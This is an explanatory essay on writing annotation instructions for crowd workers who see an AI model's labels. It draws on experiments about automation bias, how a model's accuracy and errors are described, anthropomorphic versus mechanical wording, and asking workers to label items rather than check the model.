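On the fake reviews, the descriptions made no difference to accuracy in the difficult groups. Cabrera and colleagues think that workers didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Yet with only two labels to choose from, a model that is right 20% of the time is useful, because the opposite label is right 80% of the time. These workers seem to have had the same trouble with "20%" that Lai and Tan's workers had with "50%". A description in words that gave the reason for the error might have been easier to act on.

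Cabrera and colleagues also report that workers with descriptions relied more on the AI for the ordinary items, perhaps because the AI seemed more predictable once they knew where it tended to fail. That would help on the news site, where over-correction is a risk. But the evidence is weak, with about 25 workers per group. Workers with descriptions were significantly more accurate than workers with no AI in two of the three tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than workers who had the AI without descriptions.

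The experiment also showed each description only beside the items it applied to, so participants didn't have to identify those items themselves. With a line at the top of the news site's instructions, workers would have to recognise sarcasm themselves. The site could instead use another program to flag comments that look sarcastic, if it has one that does this well.

A site that knows its model misses sarcasm should also try to fix the model, which may take only a better prompt if the model is an LLM. Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing one weakness can introduce others, so some known errors will usually be left to describe.

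### Tutorials and worked errors

Requesters can also train workers before they start. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested this with the same hotel reviews and 480 new crowd workers. Some workers read guidelines, for example that fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones tend to describe its rooms and location. Others guessed the labels of ten reviews, and after each guess saw the right label, the model's prediction and the words that had most influenced that prediction. Some got both kinds of training, and a control group got none.

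All the workers then judged 20 new reviews without the model's help. Those who had trained were right about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the model. Every type of training gave better results than none, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for examples chosen at random. Another 480 workers trained first and then got different kinds of help while they worked. Highlights that showed which words pointed to a fake review and which to a genuine one raised accuracy to around 70%. Adding the model's label, the guidelines and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate did not significantly improve on this.

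The training was mostly about how to recognise a fake review, and much less about when to distrust the model. All ten examples happened to be reviews that the model had classified correctly, so workers never saw it fail. The news site could include an error in its instructions:

> The AI labelled "Lovely to see the mayor awake for once" as not toxic. The right label is toxic, because the compliment is really an insult.

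There seems to be no direct test of including a worked error like this in labelling instructions. Fort and Sagot recommended something similar after an annotator repeated a tagging program's typical mistakes. The explanation may be the important part, since Beck and colleagues found that making errors visible early in the task had no effect.

Workers should also be able to see the example while they label. When Lai and colleagues tried out their training on 16 graduate students, four complained that there were too many guidelines to remember, and participants wanted to look at them during the task.

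### Workers who learn the example too well

Workers shown an example can learn to look for its surface features. One of Lai and Tan's participants noticed that a fake review in the practice round often used "my" and "I", and tried to match that pattern afterwards. In the trial with graduate students, 7 of the 12 who had seen examples relied on memory or pattern-matching. One reasoned, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

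*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem called instruction bias, in which workers copy patterns from the examples in their instructions. In 14 datasets of questions and similar items that crowd workers wrote to test language models, an average of about 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one pattern, as did about 61% of the items the workers wrote. To check whether the examples were responsible, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions about the duration of events. When the instructions included examples, 68% of the questions used "how long", compared with 38% when they didn't.

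Writing a question leaves more room for imitation than choosing between two labels, so the effect may be weaker in labelling. But on the news site, even a true description of the model's errors could make the labels worse. A worker who learns that "sarcastic means toxic" will relabel all 150 sarcastic comments labelled "not toxic", which corrects 60 labels and makes 90 correct ones wrong. The same worker may also pay less attention to the other comments and miss some of the 40 errors unrelated to sarcasm.

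Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. The site could likewise rotate its worked examples of the model's errors. It could also pair each example with a harmless sarcastic comment that the model labelled correctly, so that workers read sarcastic comments closely but don't change the label just because a comment is sarcastic.

### Three versions of line 1

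Before it states any figure, the site has to measure the model's accuracy on its own comments, using labels from people who haven't seen the predictions. If the model is right on 180 of 200 such comments, the estimate is 90%, with a margin of error of about four points. The site could then write:

> 1. Each comment comes with a label from an AI model. The model is right on about 90% of comments.

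This is useful for workers who expect the model to be nearly perfect, and for those who expect it to be much worse. As a frequency, the line would read:

> 1. Each comment comes with a label from an AI model. Out of every 10 labels, about 9 are right and 1 is wrong.

The information is the same, but the wrong label is harder to overlook. Lai and Tan's results give some reason to prefer this version if workers copy too much. To name a type of error, the site could write:

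> 1. Each comment comes with a label from an AI model. Its "toxic" labels are almost always right. About 1 in 9 of its "not toxic" labels is wrong, often because the comment is a sarcastic insult. Many sarcastic comments are harmless, so read the whole comment before you decide.

Only the last version gives workers a reason to check the council comment more carefully than a complaint about parking. It could also do the most damage if workers apply it mechanically, so a pilot should separately measure how often they overcorrect on harmless sarcastic comments. The site will have to update the line whenever it changes the model or the prompt. It should also add sarcastic insults to the definition of "toxic" in line 3, or lines 1 and 3 will give workers different ideas of what counts as an error.

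## Wording that separates what the model did from what the worker must do

A site can admit in line 1 that its model makes mistakes and still present each label as though it were a fact. Here are two ways of showing a worker the same prediction:

> We have identified this comment as toxic. Confirm.

> A program guessed "toxic" from word patterns. Read the comment and decide for yourself.

### What workers can infer from each version

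If the instructions say "we" labelled an item "toxic", workers who worry about their pay will probably take that as the expected answer, because the requester decides whether they get paid. If the instructions say a program produced the label, workers can disagree with it without contradicting the people who pay them.

The verb used for the model's action affects how well founded the label seems. "Identified" implies that the comment is toxic, so a worker who accepts the word has already accepted the label. "Guessed" leaves open whether the program was right, but suggests that it had little evidence. "Labelled" describes what happened without implying that the program was right or that it had little evidence.

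The first version presents toxicity as a property of the comment. In the second, "toxic" is in quotation marks as a program's output, and the worker also learns what the program based it on. Knowing this may help with the comment about the council and the toddler, which contains no rude words for the program to find.

"Confirm" allows for only one answer, so a worker who thinks the comment is harmless first has to work out whether they can disagree. The word also suggests that somebody else has already made the decision and would be to blame for a mistake. If the site asks workers to decide for themselves, they are more likely to feel responsible for the label.

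All this makes it plausible that workers would copy less with the second version. But "guessed" and "word patterns" also disparage the program, so they may work like a warning and lead workers to reject right labels along with wrong ones. They may be inaccurate, too. "Word patterns" is a fair description of an older classifier that counted words, but the site's model is probably an LLM, and it may be right more often than the worker. The site can keep the two roles apart without running the model down:

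> An AI model labelled this comment "toxic". Read the comment and choose the label that fits it best.

A pilot should include this third version, to help separate the effect of dividing the roles from the effect of disparaging the program.

### An old rule about verbs

The advice to describe computers in mechanical terms is much older than LLMs. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave it in a 1993 style guide against human-like language. According to *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), he objected to verbs such as "know", "think" and "understand" for computers, and preferred "process", "print", "compute", "store" and "search". He thought people should "use" or "operate" a computer instead of "asking" or "telling" it things, and that the computer should not call itself "I". He was concerned that human-like language could deceive people, confuse them or make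 them anxious.

A rule against using human verbs for the model would not necessarily reduce copying. A writer who follows it might replace "The program guessed 'toxic'" with "The program computed the label 'toxic'", which sounds more certain because people expect computers to compute correctly.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite AI-generated texts so that they seemed less human. Participants often removed expressions of uncertainty because they thought doubt seemed human. In one text about popular dogs, "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua" became a flat statement that both are popular pets in the UK. But on subjective topics, participants sometimes added uncertainty so that the system would not seem to have opinions. Some also corrected mistakes, which they thought made a text seem human.

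If people associate machines with a lack of doubt and error, mechanical wording could strengthen automation bias. This is only a hypothesis, since the participants were editing a system's own output and the researchers did not measure reliance. But there is also little evidence that the usual advice to make a system's output less human-like works. Cheng and colleagues found 11 papers that proposed ways to do this, and only five had tested whether the output then seemed less human.

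### What people say they trust

The main argument for mechanical wording is that human-like language makes people trust a system more than they should. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews several warnings of this kind but does not test them. Other researchers have asked people how much they trust systems with different names or descriptions.

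#### Ten names for one system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In their first experiment, 397 people each read one name and rated what it referred to on a scale from 1 to 5, without learning anything else about it. "Artificial intelligence" seemed the most human-like (2.39) and "computer" the least (1.65). But "computer" also seemed the most competent (4.23), followed by "computer program" (4.10) and "artificial intelligence" (4.01). "Sophisticated statistical model" scored only 3.44 for competence.

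Participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to their answers, although this question is the closest to what a labeller needs to know. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with humans may have hidden the effect, because participants may have thought of every system simply as "not a human".

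In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision made by a system with one of six names, or by a human manager. The system or manager either evaluated call-centre staff, based on the content and tone of their calls, or assigned maintenance work in a factory. The table gives the average trust in the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decided | Evaluating staff from their calls | Assigning maintenance work |
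| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

Of the six names for a system, "sophisticated statistical model" inspired the most trust for evaluating staff and the least for assigning work. The name could even change a study's conclusion, because for maintenance work people trusted the manager significantly more than the "algorithm" or the "artificial intelligence", but not significantly more than the "computer program" or the "robot".

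Judging the tone of a phone call is much like judging whether a comment is toxic. If the same pattern held for labelling, a site that replaced "AI model" with "sophisticated statistical model" to sound less impressive would increase workers' trust. The exact ranking may not be reliable, though, because each cell of the table has just 40 to 48 people.

The task affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for maintenance work than for evaluating staff, while trust varied by at most 1.2 points across the six names within either task. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people know how accurate a system is, which would apply to a site that states the accuracy in line 1. Some workers won't notice the name. The researchers excluded 24 participants from the second experiment because they couldn't recall the name they had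 just read.

#### Human-like and mechanical descriptions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested longer descriptions on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two personal assistants, and wrote a human-like and a mechanical description of each product, each under 80 words. Participants saw one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other in mechanical terms. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which they thought would give users better output.

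The human-like descriptions presented a product as something that thinks, acts, communicates or has biological parts. The substitutions Cheng and colleagues list include "encode" and "classify" for "understand" and "recognize", and "weighted network" for "neural network". The verbs to avoid included "identify", which presents the machine as an agent, and "predict", which suggests thought. By this standard, "The model classified this comment as toxic" is better than "The model predicts that this comment is toxic", even though "predicts" makes it clearer that the label could be wrong.

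People choosing a product for their own use picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%, which is not significantly different from half. The result was almost the same when they chose the product with the better output.

Across both studies and both questions, Inie and colleagues made 32 comparisons of individual pairs. Five were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. Four of these favoured the human-like descriptions, all for recommendation systems or personal assistants. The fifth favoured the mechanical descriptions of drones, but that preference disappeared in the second study, in which the human-like versions used biological metaphors instead of action verbs.

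Participants may have paid more attention to the products than to the wording. One explained a choice between two autonomous vehicles by saying "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". This would make a small effect of wording hard to detect, so the experiment doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't show what people would do with a wrong answer, because the products didn't exist and gave no answers.

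### What people do with the answers

#### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments, and the second measured behaviour. The researchers made three videos about LLMs, each under five minutes. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are useful for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

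In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. But people who saw the companion video reported less trust in LLMs' output than those who saw the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77). So a more human-like presentation doesn't necessarily make people trust LLMs more.

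In the second experiment, 604 people again watched one of the videos or none. They also answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they saw an answer and an explanation from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half of its explanations contradicted its answer.

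| Video | Share of answers that matched Theta's |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% |
| LLMs as machines | 75.1% |
| LLMs as tools | 74.4% |
| LLMs as companions | 76.6% |

The differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Participants were poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They gave Theta's answer about 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, though this difference was not quite significant. Some participants may already have held the same mistaken belief, and no group answered without Theta, so the 80% figure overstates copying.

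The machine video did have an effect when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it gave Theta's answer in 57% of these cases, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. The researchers conclude that presenting LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant.

This is the best behavioural evidence for mechanical framing, but it doesn't show that people became better at rejecting wrong answers. Half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so rejecting more of them wouldn't by itself have made people more accurate. The main analysis also didn't test whether any video changed how often people followed wrong answers. On the news site, a worker could notice a contradiction only if the model gave a reason with its label, for example by calling the council comment "not toxic" because it "mocks the council's intelligence".

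It is hard to know whether a sentence in the instructions would have more or less effect than these videos. A five-minute video contains far more information, but it was about LLMs in general, and participants watched it once, before the questions. The sentence that introduces a label appears next to every comment.

#### A greeting before the answer

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, measured perception and behaviour in a trivia game. In one experiment, 50 people played with two AI agents that gave only the start of a response, such as "I believe it's...", and not the answer. Players could either rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look up the answer later for no points. One agent began half its responses with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

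On average, the greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. A study that measured only warmth could have greatly exaggerated the change in people's behaviour. This is also a reason to be cautious about Langer and colleagues' trust ratings.

Players also never saw the agent's answer, so they couldn't check it. The experiment measured how readily they relied on the agent in general, which is closer to an acceptance threshold than to the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

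#### "I'm not sure" and "It is not clear"

A system can express doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", or impersonally, as in "It is not clear, but...". According to Zhou and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people in a medical setting were less likely to rely on answers hedged with personal pronouns than on answers hedged without them. If so, avoiding "I", as Shneiderman advised, could make people rely more on uncertain answers.

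One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the answer, while "It is not clear" may only mean that the question is hard. On the news site, "The model is unsure about this label" would give a worker a reason to check the label. "This comment is hard to classify" might instead make the worker doubt their own judgement and keep the model's label. The site can avoid this without first-person wording by making clear that the doubt is about the model's label.

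The effect of expressing doubt also seems to depend on what people are used to. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied less on moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's..." when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. If every label on the news site came with the word "guessed", workers might soon stop noticing it. If the model's confidence scores match its accuracy reasonably well, the site could write "labelled" for most comments and "guessed" only where the score is low.

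### How far behaviour supports the advice

The experiments differ in what they measured:

| Study | What varied | Perception or stated trust? | Whether people followed the system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langer and colleagues | Name of the system | Yes | No |
| Inie and colleagues | Human-like or mechanical description | Yes | No |
| *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* | Video about LLMs | Yes | Yes, but the main analysis did not compare the videos on wrong answers alone |
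| Zhou and colleagues | Greeting before the response | Yes | Yes, but with the answers hidden |
| Schroeder and colleagues | "From AI" above the suggestions | Yes | Yes, but without known correct labels |

None of these studies changed the sentence that introduces a label and counted how often workers accepted wrong labels. The claim that separating the model's part from the worker's reduces copying therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what workers infer. The closest behavioural results suggest any effect would be small. The four video groups differed by about two percentage points, greetings raised reliance by 1.7%, and the words "from AI" changed agreement with GPT-4's labels by at most six points.

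Wording can't remove anchoring either, because the worker still sees the label before judging the comment.

Confirming a small effect would also be expensive. A pilot like the one for the warning would need about 438 workers in each arm to detect a fall in undercorrection from 50% to 45%. A neutral sentence costs nothing and is unlikely to do harm, so the site could reasonably adopt one without a pilot, but it shouldn't rely on that sentence to solve a copying problem.

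### Rewriting the first half of line 4

The news site introduces each prediction in line 4:

> 4. This comment is not toxic, according to the AI. Is this correct?

Workers read a claim about the comment before they find out where it came from. The site could put the model first:

> 4. The AI model labelled this comment "not toxic". Is that the right label for the comment?

The first sentence is now true whether or not the comment is toxic, and it neither praises nor disparages the model. "The AI model" matches the name in line 1, so workers won't wonder whether the label came from another system. The question also had to change slightly, because "Is this correct?" could now mean "Did the model really give this label?" Workers still have to check the model's label, which is a different task from labelling the comment themselves.

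## Asking workers to predict the model, check it, or label the item

A worker could read line 4 of the news site's instructions as any of three questions. The model labels the council comment "not toxic", but the right label is "toxic", assuming the site has added sarcastic insults to its definition of toxicity.

| Question | Correct response |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction question: What will the model say? | "Not toxic" |
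| Checking question: Is the model right? | "No" |
| Labelling question: What is the correct label? | "Toxic" |

When the model is right about a comment, the correct answers to all three questions lead to the same label. A worker can therefore answer the wrong question for most of a batch without anyone noticing. The mistake shows only on comments the model gets wrong, where it looks like copying.

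For example, a worker may think the task is to predict the model's answer, and enter "not toxic" despite finding the comment insulting. The site would count this as accepting a wrong label, although the model hasn't persuaded the worker.

Suppose workers who understand the task accept 40% of the model's wrong labels, but one worker in ten answers the prediction question instead and always reports the model's label. Undercorrection is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%. A warning that the model makes mistakes won't remove the extra six percentage points, because a worker who is reporting the model's label has no reason to change it when it is wrong.

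In at least one experiment, workers who always answer "yes" don't seem to explain the copying. Beck and colleagues left out everyone who gave the same answer to all ten items about emissions figures, and their main findings didn't change.

People can also make the opposite mistake and give their own opinion when asked for a prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to guess an LLM's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were university students with good English, and most used LLMs often, but the guidelines still told them, in a section marked "very important", to guess the robot's answer and not give their own opinion. They also had to write a short reason for each guess, and the guidelines listed "I think the correct answer is yes" as an unhelpful one. The news site could ask for reasons in a small pilot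 to find out whether its workers are labelling the item, with reasons like "It compares the council to a toddler", or predicting the model, with reasons like "the AI usually misses sarcasm".

### What the prediction question is for

Researchers test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its behaviour. A model is simulatable if people can do this for new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the output for an altered input. In a counterfactual test, a moderator on the news site might see that the model labelled the council comment "not toxic", then predict its label for the same comment with "Brilliant plan" changed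 to "Stupid plan".

Being able to predict the model's output is useful because, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) points out, understanding a model includes knowing when it is likely to be correct and what biases it has. A moderator who can predict that the model will miss sarcasm knows to check its labels on sarcastic posts.

People can't reliably predict an LLM's behaviour from its own explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. It then answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. On yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations matched the model's actual answers only about 80% of the time.

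Workers who predict a model's answers also have to follow its reasoning when it is wrong. If a model has claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, the best prediction is that it will also say pigs can. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to follow the model's explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Annotators had to answer at least 9 of 11 exam questions correctly before they could start. Even so, Cohen's kappa between annotators was only 0.50 on factual questions, and 0.27 when they predicted which of two replies a model would prefer. Labellers need to notice that the claim about pigs is wrong rather than follow it, so it seems unwise to have the same workers do both tasks in one session.

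People may also overestimate how well they understand a model. When Hong and Roth's volunteers saw the LLM's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how some researchers now use an LLM instead of a person to predict what a model will do, because studies with people are hard to scale. But the LLM that Hong and Roth used for this matched their volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. A site that wants to know what its workers expect from the model will therefore have to ask them.

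### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) noted that few studies had tested whether explanations help people predict the true answer rather than the model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had compared the two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). They showed crowd workers 24 pictures of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time.

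In one experiment, 183 people read the true fat content of each plate and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. Everyone who got explanations saw two kinds. One showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

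| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this form | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct responses when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output trusted it more when it gave examples, while people who made decisions with its help trusted it more when it listed ingredients. People predicted the AI's errors equally well whether it gave examples or listed ingredients, but those making decisions resisted its errors much more often when it gave examples. A designer who ran only the prediction experiment would have seen no difference in accuracy between the two forms. A designer who asked the decision-makers which form they preferred would have chosen ingredients, and users would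 have accepted more errors.

The differences in trust are small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people who predict an AI's answer have to study its explanations, whereas people who make decisions can skip them and accept the answer. The participants making decisions may have found the ingredient lists tiring, so they accepted the AI's answers without reading them.

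The 40% figure also shows how hard it is to keep the questions separate. Each question had two possible answers, so people who failed to predict the AI's wrong answer gave the true one, which was on the screen. They may not have noticed that the AI had mistaken beets for bacon, or they may have unintentionally answered the question about the food instead. Overall, people's predictions were right only 64% of the time, though giving the true answer every time would have made them right 75% of the time.

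People who worked alone were right on only 46% of the plates, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer from the AI might have made the same mistake without it. The comparison between the two forms is still fair, because the same people used both.

Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people make these decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred examples, like the people who had predicted the AI and unlike those who had made the same decisions silently. The group was small, but the researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. If the news site watches a few workers think aloud as they label comments, those workers may likewise be more careful than the rest.

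### Apartment prices

In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked everyone who had a model to first guess what price it would predict for an apartment. Participants then saw the model's price and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for.

Some participants saw a simple model with its workings on display. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment of 750 square feet with one bedroom and two bathrooms, that gives:

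> 2 × $350,000 + 750 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000

The apartment had sold for $649,000, so the correct response to the prediction question is about $1.2 million. Anyone can work this out without considering whether a second bathroom adds that much value to a one-bedroom apartment.

People who saw the simple model's workings predicted its prices better than people who saw any other version. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it closely. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the complex model with hidden workings. The researchers had planned the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. On an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a model's workings corrected its inflated price less than people who couldn't.

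#### Can a guess about the model become an anchor?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the prediction question was partly responsible. Each participant's guess about the model stayed on the screen while they gave their own price. People who understood the simple model had correctly guessed that it would give a high price, which may have raised their own estimates. People who couldn't see how the model worked often assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower.

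But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the model's workings still corrected it less in a later experiment with 800 people, where the researchers dropped the prediction question. The difference largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, which suggests that people busy with the model's arithmetic had overlooked it.

In a pilot for another of their experiments, participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's price for it. Those who had learned from earlier apartments how the simple model worked gave first estimates closer to its prices than other participants did. They may have begun to value apartments the way the model did. If so, hiding the prediction won't make labels fully independent once workers have learned to anticipate it.

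#### A model or a human expert

In the experiment that measured weight of advice, 197 people read that the prices came from a "Human Expert", and another 198 saw the same prices from a "Model" whose workings were hidden. The two groups did not differ significantly in how close their final estimates were to the suggested prices (*p* = 0.66) or in weight of advice (*p* = 0.70).

This supplies the comparison with a human source that Schroeder and colleagues' experiment lacked, though it doesn't prove that the source made no difference. If people follow an expert's number about as much as a model's, a special trust in machines is unlikely to be the main reason they follow the model. Earlier research found that people followed algorithms more than humans when they knew nothing about the quality of the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think their participants behaved differently because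 they saw twelve of the prices and could form their own opinion of them.

### Why a yes-or-no check favours the model

Asking workers whether the model's label is correct makes that label the default. Workers can finish by answering "yes", but they have to be confident enough to overrule the model to answer "no", so those who can't decide will probably say "yes".

The question also changes the standard that a label has to meet. A worker asked whether "not toxic" is right may only consider whether it is a reasonable label. Suppose a worker finds both labels defensible for 100 borderline comments. They might call half of the comments toxic if asked to label them, but could accept the model's label on all 100, whatever it was, if asked to check it. The worker wouldn't have made any outright mistakes, but the site would get the model's labels back and learn very little about the worker's opinion.

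This argument is based on reasoning about how the question works rather than on an experiment that changed only the question. A default also doesn't stop people from correcting errors they notice. For example, the German students who worked with Beck, Lee and colleagues' fixed model changed its "comment" label to "unrelated" 99 times.

### A comparison with and without the model's labels

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, tried both ways of working before choosing one. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3, had labelled a large set of Polish texts, marking which of 24 labels, such as "ironic", "sad" or "offensive", applied to each. Two annotators then checked a sample to find out how reliable these labels were.

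In a study by Langner and colleagues, annotators first checked 40 texts with the LLM's labels in view and corrected the labels they disagreed with. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the LLM, between 70% and 80% of the time. They then labelled texts without seeing the LLM's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, though the paper doesn't report the size of the drop, and the work took about 50% longer. Langner and colleagues therefore went back to showing the labels, and the annotators checked another 160 texts that way.

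The time saved is a good reason to show annotators the LLM's labels, but the small fall in agreement when the labels are hidden is a weak one. If agreement with the LLM fell from 75% to 72%, for example, excess agreement would be only 3 points, but the estimated copying rate would be 0.03 ÷ 0.28, or about 11%. Those copies would all be on labels that the annotators would otherwise have disagreed with, which are the labels that matter most for a reliability check.

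The order of the two rounds could also have hidden some of the effect. The same two annotators apparently did both, so they had already seen how the LLM used each label before they worked without it. They had no written definitions, which gave them more reason to adopt its usage. This kind of influence can last. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts who saw a model's suggestions tended to favour the labels it predicted. This tendency continued after the suggestions stopped in one of the two datasets, but faded in the other. Langner and colleagues don't report whether the annotators labelled the same texts in both rounds. If the texts were the same, the annotators may have remembered some of the LLM's labels.

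The published agreement scores fit this concern but don't confirm it. The two annotators scored 0.791 with each other, but 0.818 and 0.803 with the LLM, on a measure that ignores labels neither side applied and gives 1 for perfect agreement. That could happen if the LLM's labels had influenced both annotators. It could also happen without copying, because each LLM label was the majority result of three runs, so the LLM's labels probably contained fewer random errors than one person's.

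Langner and colleagues wanted to measure how reliable the LLM was, which calls for independent labels. They could have given a random quarter of the texts to annotators who had never seen the LLM's labels, which would have been a better check and still saved most of the time.

### "What would most people say?"

Langner and colleagues asked their annotators to mark every emotion a text might evoke in "a general reader". A requester might ask a similar question, "What would most people say?" This differs from asking for the worker's own label, because a worker can be offended by a comment and still expect most readers to laugh.

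Asking workers how other people would react might reduce copying. Workers have to picture real readers, and those afraid to give an unpopular opinion can report that most readers would be offended without admitting that they are offended themselves.

But the question also gives workers a better reason to use the model's label. If the site asks, "Do you find this comment toxic?", a worker who felt insulted already knows the answer. The same worker may be only 60% sure that most readers would agree. If the model matches the majority of readers 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the worker's, the chance that its "not toxic" is right is:

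> 0.80 × 0.40 ÷ (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 73%

The worker's best answer would then be "not toxic". An LLM has learned from text written by many people, so workers might reasonably treat its label like the result of an opinion poll.

There seems to be little direct evidence on which of these effects is stronger. Langner and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this, because the annotators answered the same question in both rounds. The news site could test it with four groups of workers, one for each question with the model's label and one for each without it, and compare excess agreement between the questions.

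Asking workers what most people would say also discards information about disagreement. If 60% of readers would find a comment toxic, about six of ten workers will call it toxic when the site asks for their own opinion. If the site asks what most people would say and all ten guess correctly, all ten will answer "toxic", and the site might mistake a divisive comment for a clear case.

### Rewriting the second half of line 4

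The last version of line 4 ended with a checking question, "Is that the right label for the comment?" The site could replace it with a labelling question:

> 4. The AI model labelled this comment "not toxic". By the definition in line 3, is the comment "toxic" or "not toxic"?

Instead of answering "yes", workers now have to name a label whether or not they agree with the model. The site should leave both options unselected, or the model's label will become the default again. The reference to line 3 is there so that workers judge the comment by the site's definition, not by what the AI would say or what they personally find offensive. That definition mentions "a reasonable reader", so workers still have to think about other people to some extent, but they don't have to guess how a majority would vote.

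To find workers who have misunderstood the question, the site could add a practice comment such as "Get lost, you idiot" and show the AI's label as "not toxic". Almost anyone who reads the comment will see that the label is wrong, so a worker who chooses "not toxic" has probably misread the question or skipped the comment. A sarcastic comment would work less well, because a worker who chose the wrong label might have missed the sarcasm.

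If the site also wants to know how well people can predict its model's labels, it should hide the AI's label and ask, "Which label do you think the AI gave this comment?" It should ask a separate group of workers, so that guessing the AI's label doesn't bias the labels workers give themselves.

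## Answering first, the cost of disagreeing, and pay

Under the revised line 4, workers give a label instead of a yes or no, but they still read the model's "not toxic" before they judge the council comment for themselves. The site can also change when the prediction appears, how much extra work disagreeing takes, and what it pays workers for.

### Two-stage answering

In two-stage answering, the site saves a label that the worker gives alone, then shows the model's prediction and lets the worker revise. The first answer is independent of the model, so the site can use it to test the model. The site can also compare it with the final answer to see how often each worker switches to the model's label. The site has to lock the first answer before showing the prediction, or some workers will go back and change it to match. Workers also need a reason to take the first answer seriously, since they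 know they will get a second chance. Bo and colleagues let people earn a bonus for both answers, which should help here too.

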